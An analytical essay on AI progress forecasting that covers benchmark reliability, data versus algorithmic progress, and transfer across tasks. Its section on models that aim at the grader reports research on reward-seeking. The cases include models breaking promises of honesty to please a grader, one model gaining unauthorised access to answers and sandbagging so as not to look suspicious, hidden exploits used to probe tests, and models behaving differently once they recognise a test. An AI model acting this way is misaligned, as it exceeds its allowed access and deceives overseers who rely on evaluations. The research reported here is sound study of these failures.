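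Reed concludes that companies can inflate SWE-bench scores without getting more of their models' changes accepted. One step in METR's data fits this: Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. They had accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, and the later step from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Over the whole period, then, usefulness rose with the scores, though perhaps more slowly. METR estimates that the maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic ones, but considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when only the best models of their time are counted.

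The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. All five models are also well behind those of December 2026, which may do better or worse on this measure.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder and more realistic than its predecessor. AI agents and experienced engineers examined the suspicious tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working programs for lacking details that weren't in the instructions, while others let incomplete programs pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

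Before the audit, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the tasks were broken, so even if the top model had solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Its score therefore partly measured something other than the intended skill. But broken tasks can account for at most about 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least about 27 must have come from sound tasks.

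Code accepted into real software offers another check on whether higher scores reflect greater ability. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes estimated to require more than 24 hours of work. These estimates are rough, but the project accepted the changes, and the trend would be hard to explain if coding models had only become better at benchmarks.

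### Models that aim at the grader

The errors described so far mostly come from accidental flaws in the test. They get worse if a model infers what the grader rewards and does that instead of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the task behave the same way whenever the grader rewards doing the task.

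To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the two aims conflict. They took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one behaviour and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The more a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, with everything else the same, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

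In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

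Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who saw only the score would have had little reason to worry.

It isn't clear how general the trend in o3 is, because it varied between evaluations and comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 blog post by vigji (2026), tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found large differences between families of models, using about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat. The Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless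 the instructions asked them to look for exploits, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new problems much more readily.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that training on a greater variety of tasks would make the problem worse, even though each flawed grader would matter less. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

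The more environments there are, the less often the model meets any one of them, so a trick that works in only one raises the score less often. Working out what the grader rewards raises the score in all of them, as do useful habits such as planning ahead and checking one's work. Variety should therefore help both to spread, and we can't tell from this argument alone which will spread faster.

Reward-seeking also matters outside experiments designed to detect it. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and found in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

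In another METR evaluation, which Højmark and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. However, the Qwen 3 models were slow to learn to cheat, which suggests that training against tests need not lead to frequent cheating.

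A reassuring result on a test for reward-seeking can still mislead, because the model may have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and chose the user's preference for that reason.

### What limits the loss

If a score contains no error, selecting harder on it can only help. In mathematics, a proof checker comes close to giving an error-free score, provided the statement it checks is the one people meant. Most other tests contain errors, but there are ways to limit them.

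One remedy is to retest the winner on fresh, hidden problems. In the example with normal errors, the best of 10,000 candidates scored about 5.4. On a new test with independent errors, it would score about 2.7 on average, which is its true ability. The retest would show how much of the loop's progress was real. The loop would have to use the new test sparingly, because selecting on it thousands of times would inflate the scores again.

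Another is to combine several independent measures. If the loop averages four tests with unrelated errors, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and the top scorer among 10,000 candidates has an ability of about 3.4 instead of 2.7. With perfect information, it would be 3.9. But if half of the error variance is common to all the tests, even an unlimited number of them can't raise the top scorer's ability above about 3.1. Automatic tests that ignore untidy code all miss the same problem, so asking one maintainer would help more than adding a thousand more of these tests.

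Developers can also keep updating the grader. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with fresh feedback for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the true score. New feedback would help the grader with answers unlike those it was trained on, but not with ordinary noise.

Reed is right that an isolated loop would eventually run short of fresh feedback. But checking a loop's progress takes much less outside information than learning a job from scratch. METR needed only four maintainers and 296 changes to find a gap of 24 percentage points. An AI company could run similar checks on its own engineers' work every week and use them to judge new learning algorithms as well as new models.

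This would be much harder for Reed's own example. He asks how Claude 8 could tell from a "Become-POTUS eval" alone whether it had made Claude 9 better at becoming president. Nobody can hold a few hundred trial elections to check whether such a test works, and several versions of it might all be wrong in the same way. For work like this, a loop could raise its scores for years with very little gain in ability.

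In coding, however, the evidence suggests that score gains are partly real. Maintainers accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests, and much of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro must have come from sound tasks. If half of each score gain is real, a research loop still improves, though more slowly than its scores suggest.

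## Has recent progress come from better algorithms or from more data?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on how fast AI software has improved in the past, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common formula for the returns to research:

*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

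Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

The formula reliably predicts progress in an isolated laboratory only if the laboratory could repeat whatever produced the past improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured *r* is 1.4, but half of the growth in efficiency came from data that companies bought from outside experts. Without those purchases, *r* would be 0.7, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

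### Patel's case for data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that data explains most of the progress. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient over the past few years. In his view, companies have mainly given them more and better data, and have used more computing power to produce it.

Patel starts by comparing how much data models and people learn from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, takes in about 200 million words by the age of eighteen. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what the person took in, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. There is a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand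 to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's first sixteen years as practice.

Models need a lot of data after pretraining too. Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring rules and explain their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The model needs the experts' examples to get its first successes, which it can then learn from.

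Patel regards reinforcement learning itself as a way of making data, since attempts that pass a verifier become training examples.

Patel also points to how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't see the tricks in the leader's training code. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks were driving most of the progress.

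This is weaker evidence than the comparison with people. If a company trained a better model with a new algorithm, rivals could copy much of the model's ability by training on its answers, without learning the algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities, and training it took 3% of the computing power. The same article notes that rivals would also catch up quickly if they could easily replicate each other's algorithms. A lag of four months is therefore compatible with either explanation. We can also learn little from it about how the leading company makes progress, since that company has no better model to copy.

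### Would a bigger model need less data?

Current models may learn slowly partly because they are too small. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at about five trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Larger models do get more out of each example, but Patel thinks size can't close the gap. He bases this on the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

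*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data.

Training takes computing power in proportion to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. Adding 1% to *N* shrinks the parameter penalty by about *a*%, and the matching cut of 1% in *D* raises the data penalty by about *b*%. At the best split the two effects cancel:

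*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*

The parameter penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to equal the old total without raising the loss. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that achieves this,

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

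With the published values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the answer is about 8.5. A corrected fit by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give about 7. Increasing the parameters only twentyfold, from five trillion to the brain's 100 trillion, cuts the data by a factor of about 4.5 with the original values. All of these factors are small compared with a gap of at least 50,000.

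The derivation assumes that the developer has split the budget in the best way for training, but companies often train a smaller model on much more data because it costs less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that frontier models are trained on up to a hundred times the usual optimal amount of data for their size. For a model trained on a hundred times the optimum, the same algebra gives a data saving of about 140-fold. Size may therefore explain more of the gap than Patel's calculation suggests. But even after that saving, the model would need at least 350 times as much text as a person.

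The law also describes only one way of training over a limited range of sizes, so extending it to infinitely many parameters is doubtful. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve. If he is right, a much more efficient way of learning exists, which helps Forethought's case because that case depends on automated researchers finding one.

### What a person knows before starting

The comparison may overstate how quickly people learn, because they don't start a new skill from nothing. A teenager learning to drive already knows how objects move, what other people are likely to do and which way is down.

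In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play video games. They redrew a simple platform game to remove cues that people rely on, for example by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks or hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. Masking the main object cues together raised the time players took to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty. Most of the changes made little difference to a learning program playing a smaller, related game, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built general assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a game-playing program, which then learned new Atari-style games about as efficiently as people do.

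These experiments show that a lot of quick learning is applying old knowledge, so it is misleading to compare an experienced person with a blank network. They don't explain how a child gets the knowledge in the first place. Evolution must supply some of it. But Patel points out that the human genome takes up at most three gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution mostly found good settings and goals for learning, and that the brain learns the rest within a lifetime.

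A child also sees, hears and touches things. Patel estimates that this sensory information amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At a hundred billion, a model trained on ten trillion tokens would have only a hundred times as much data as a person. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the amount of sensory data can't be what makes people clever. This is a good reply, though a blind child still moves around, handles objects and finds out what happens, which a model trained on web pages does not.

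Today's models already learn quickly from material in their prompts. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool correctly straight away, with no change to its parameters. This ability matters more for Reed's argument than the size of the pretraining corpus, because the argument depends on *n*, the number of examples that an already trained system needs for a new job. If ten examples in a prompt were enough for most jobs, collecting them would take very little time.

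Companies' spending suggests that ten are not enough. They would be unlikely to hire hundreds of experts per skill if a well-chosen prompt worked as well, although some of that money probably buys reliability at tasks the models can already partly do. Patel also argues that even if evolution justifies the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, it doesn't explain why each further skill takes so much data. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

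The sample-efficiency gap is real, but its size depends on what one counts, and it measures only how inefficient models are now. A model could have become ten times more efficient since 2020 and still be far less efficient than a child, so the gap does not show how much of models' improvement came from data.

### Progress as a remainder

Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they usually suppose that

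*C* = *A* × *T*,

where *C* is an index of AI capabilities and *T* is the computing power used in training, and then calculate *A* as *C*/*T*. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain. Anything that makes models better without using more computing power ends up in *A*, including better data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced one of the most careful estimates of this kind. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

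capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra computing power helps and *b* is the quality of everything else. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the developer had used the same recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* had risen by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability had therefore fallen each year by a factor of

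exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is large. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Epoch AI found a wider range across the literature, from about 1.1 to 300. Its best guess was about 10, including reinforcement learning and other later training.

Ho and colleagues define a recipe as "algorithms and data", so a rise in *b* could come from either, and they don't claim to separate the two. Their scale consists of benchmark scores, which companies can raise by training on material that resembles the questions.

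Anthropic's recent statements leave the same ambiguity. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. The company also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there points out that the very largest models may have used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms rather than just more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic did not get ahead simply by using more chips. But McCandlish was comparing algorithms with computing power, and the data that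 Anthropic buys could count as part of either.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that getting more out of the same computing power is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

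The jump could have happened without AI speeding up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an explanation consistent with public information, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The loss figures don't show how much of the improvement came from data, because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. A model trained on more or better code would do well on that text even if the learning algorithm had not changed.

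Pretraining loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. Whether to call this progress in algorithms or in data is partly a matter of taste, because it required both working out how to make the training succeed and building the tasks.

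### Old ideas on bigger computers

The large estimates of algorithmic progress are also puzzling when compounded over several years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a model would be a million times more efficient than one released six years earlier. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI doubts that the differences between their designs produced a gain anywhere near that large.

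In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular innovations, starting from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small networks with individual innovations removed and measured how much extra computing power each network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined, they made the network 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

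The missing gains seem to depend on scale. In experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs at different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, that advantage was a factor of 352. A later improvement in how developers divide computing power between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Including smaller innovations, the total gain was a factor of 3,360, and the switch to transformers and the improved division of computing power accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

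Much of the recent progress in algorithms may therefore come from one or two old ideas that became more useful as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. This would make a software explosion less likely, because the number of chips stays fixed in that scenario. The second idea also depends on data. It was a correction showing that developers should train on more text than they had thought best, so it helps only companies that have the text.

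Davidson thinks the problem for forecasts is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 computing power to match it, so the company reports an algorithmic gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new algorithms with the 2025 computing power, it might have found a gain of 2.5 times. The example shows why measuring progress over short periods limits the bias. The bias is large when someone credits a 2017 invention with everything it achieves at 2023 levels of computing power.

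Gundlach and colleagues' result is itself an extrapolation from very small networks, with at most 29 million parameters. It is also weak evidence about the contribution of data, because they ran no experiments on datasets. They estimated from other studies that better data was worth at most a factor of three, but left this out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. Their total is smaller than the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they list data selection among several possible explanations for the difference. They also measured progress by the loss on held-out text, which is a poor way to detect better data. Training on a set of well-explained mathematics problems could make a model much more useful while hardly improving its prediction of ordinary web pages.

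### Old models on new data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most of the remainder came from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he observed that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge suspects that it could still answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures.

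If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because companies chose data to resemble the tests and scores rose faster than general ability. He doesn't think this makes the gains worthless, since people chose the tests to measure skills they care about. He says he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see which change matters more.

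Patel and Han ran an experiment like this in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models from scratch on many of the possible combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Because the training text varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rather than on loss.

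At the largest budget tested, the change in data was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 12.0, and the change in models was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. This is the only measurement described here that varies data and algorithms separately.

The split is less precise than it looks. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Either the gains overlap or the measurements contain a lot of error. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because patents are little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might have reversed their ranking.

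The biggest limitation is scale. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they stopped the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment on tiny models can't detect this benefit, so algorithms may account for much more than a third of the progress at frontier scale.

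Some people close to the field give algorithms more of the credit. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, attributes 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms, counting spending on data separately. This figure is a guess, as are most other estimates.

### What an isolated laboratory could repeat

Even if data accounted for two thirds of the gains, an isolated laboratory might manage more than the remaining third, because some improvements in data need nothing from outside.

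Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same huge web crawl. Researchers improved them mainly by finding better ways to extract and filter text that was already available. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this too, by training small models on different selections and keeping whichever worked best. This part of data progress might even speed up, though Patel and Han note that there is a limit to what filtering a fixed stock of text can achieve.

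An isolated laboratory could also keep generating data by reinforcement learning wherever it has a verifier, but it could not ask a tax lawyer how she handled an odd case last week or learn how a hospital reorganised its wards. Reed's argument therefore depends mainly on how much of the progress came from new information about the outside world, which none of these studies measures.

We also can't infer from companies' spending whether recent progress came from better algorithms or more data. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge, two large data suppliers, at around a billion dollars each in 2025, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. So expert data must be worth a lot to them. But a company might pay for it because nothing else works, or because it is a quick way to add a skill that customers want this year.

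The biggest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han's experiment doesn't cover, although they acknowledge that it produced many of the gains of the past two years. Companies also use most of the expert-written tasks for reinforcement learning. Forecasters are right to extrapolate from the growth in efficiency since 2024 if better training methods produced most of the recent gains, but not if those tasks did, because that growth would then be a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve without outside help.

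An AI company could test this by running last year's and this year's training methods with the same computing power, each with and without the data it had bought from outside in between. Davidson wants companies to publish efficiency gains measured at constant computing power. The same comparison with outside data also held constant would give an *r* that applied to Reed's isolated laboratory. This *r* would probably be lower than the one in current forecasts. But some of those forecasts assume that software improves only threefold a year, which Epoch AI considers too low, so even the corrected figure could be above 1.

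## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

A laboratory cut off from the world could still train its models on mathematics and programming without limit. If that training made the models better at everything else, the laboratory would need much less outside data than Reed supposes. His argument would hold, even with a very fast research loop, if the models improved only at mathematics and programming.

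### Two explanations for uneven ability

Models perform unevenly even within one profession. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The two groups of tasks took people about the same amount of time.

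Reed's explanation for this is that models are good at whatever they could practise in training. The rival explanation is that every task draws partly on a general ability that is still growing, and that models will improve in their weak areas as it grows.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds something like the second view. When Patel pressed him in an interview on whether reinforcement learning generalises, Amodei compared it with pretraining in the days of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 learned from web pages, a wider range of text than earlier models had used, and could make a rough attempt at tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do, such as summarising. If reinforcement learning develops the same way, broad ability will appear once companies train on enough kinds of task. Reed finds the analogy weak.

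The unevenness itself can't tell us who is right. Suppose a model's ability at task *i* is

*g* + *c*ᵢ,

where *g* is the common ability and *c*ᵢ comes from practice at that kind of task. A model with a large *c* for coding and a small one for law looks jagged whether or not *g* is growing. The gap between coding and law can even widen while the model improves at both. To separate the explanations, we have to look at tasks that the trainers left out and calculate

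transfer = (gain on tasks left out of training) / (gain on tasks in training).

Reed's explanation predicts a figure near 0 for most pairs of tasks, and a strong form of Amodei's predicts one near 1.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skill carries over between two nearly identical tasks. A model played a card game in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning under the old rule raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%. Training it to imitate worked solutions instead lowered the rate to 3.4%.

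In a street-navigation task, models trained with compass directions were tested with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised their per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training by imitation lowered it to 1.3%. So how well a skill carries over depends heavily on the training method, and a small change in the rules can still make most of what a model has learned useless.

Training in one subject can substantially improve performance in another. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics alone to train two models that already reasoned fairly well. On AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, the smaller model gained 14.6 percentage points and the larger one 17.2. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they gained 6.8 and 5.8 points. The programming gain was therefore about 0.47 times the mathematics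 gain for the smaller model and 0.34 times for the larger, although points on two different tests are not strictly comparable.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most of the models that excelled at mathematics had not carried their gains over to the other subjects. Because companies had trained these models in many different ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields too, but the copy trained by imitation often lost general abilities, apparently because imitation changed the model's internal workings much more.

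Two other studies from 2025 found narrower transfer, even with reinforcement learning. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but it improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables only when trained on those tasks.

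In *Breaking Barriers*, Chuxuan Hu and colleagues compared published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and also trained their own models on one field at a time. In both cases, reinforcement learning produced large gains on tasks resembling the training tasks, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish in fields that required a different kind of reasoning.

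Cheng and colleagues' explanation would account for much of this disagreement. Their model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and much less of the other three fields. Reinforcement learning on one subject may teach a model to use knowledge it already has in another, for example by working step by step and checking for mistakes, but it can't teach the model to use knowledge it lacks.

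Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Spurious Rewards* that fits this explanation. When they trained a Qwen model on mathematics with correct rewards, its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 points. With random rewards, it still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from bringing out habits the model already had. Random rewards often failed to help other families of models. Many transfer experiments use Qwen models, so some of the transfer they measure may also come from bringing out existing habits.

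A transfer of a third to a half between mathematics and programming is more than the piecemeal gains Reed describes. But hospital management is much less like mathematics than programming is, and these experiments suggest that transfer shrinks when the new field is less similar and when the model knows less about it. The experiments also used small models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies do, so Amodei could reply that they shouldn't be expected to produce a GPT-2 moment.

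### What the mathematics results add

At the frontier, practice on checkable problems has carried over to much harder problems in the same subject. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

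AI's success in mathematics doesn't appear to come mainly from finding counterexamples, even though a computer can search through enormous numbers of candidates and needs only one that works. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share in a collection that OpenAI released in October, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. Most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement.

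That release also offers rare evidence of how often a model fails. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems. It reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the collection and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so at least some of the remaining 94% might be solved with more computing power.

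These results count against the strictest version of the coverage explanation. Engineers can't build a training task around the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone has found it, so the models must have combined skills from easier problems in new ways. The results also span most areas of mathematics, which is hard to explain as separate fixes to the training.

But mathematics has proof checkers, so it is the subject where we would most expect an isolated laboratory to succeed. Reed can accept all of these results and still deny that a model that can prove theorems would know how to run a factory.

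### Longer tasks and tasks that are hard to score

METR has followed AI progress on a wider range of technical work since 2019's models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and gives the same task to an AI agent. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which in its simplest form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the AI works. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each one, so the length of a "two-hour task" is closer to the time a new contractor would need than the time someone who knows the project would need.

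The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had recruited unusually fast or slow people.

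The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also add different amounts of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates this relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour, then climbs steadily. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but has less bearing on growth beyond the first hour.

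Almost all of these tasks are in software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can mark them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole, much as the SWE-bench maintainers did, instead of by automatic tests.

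For its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

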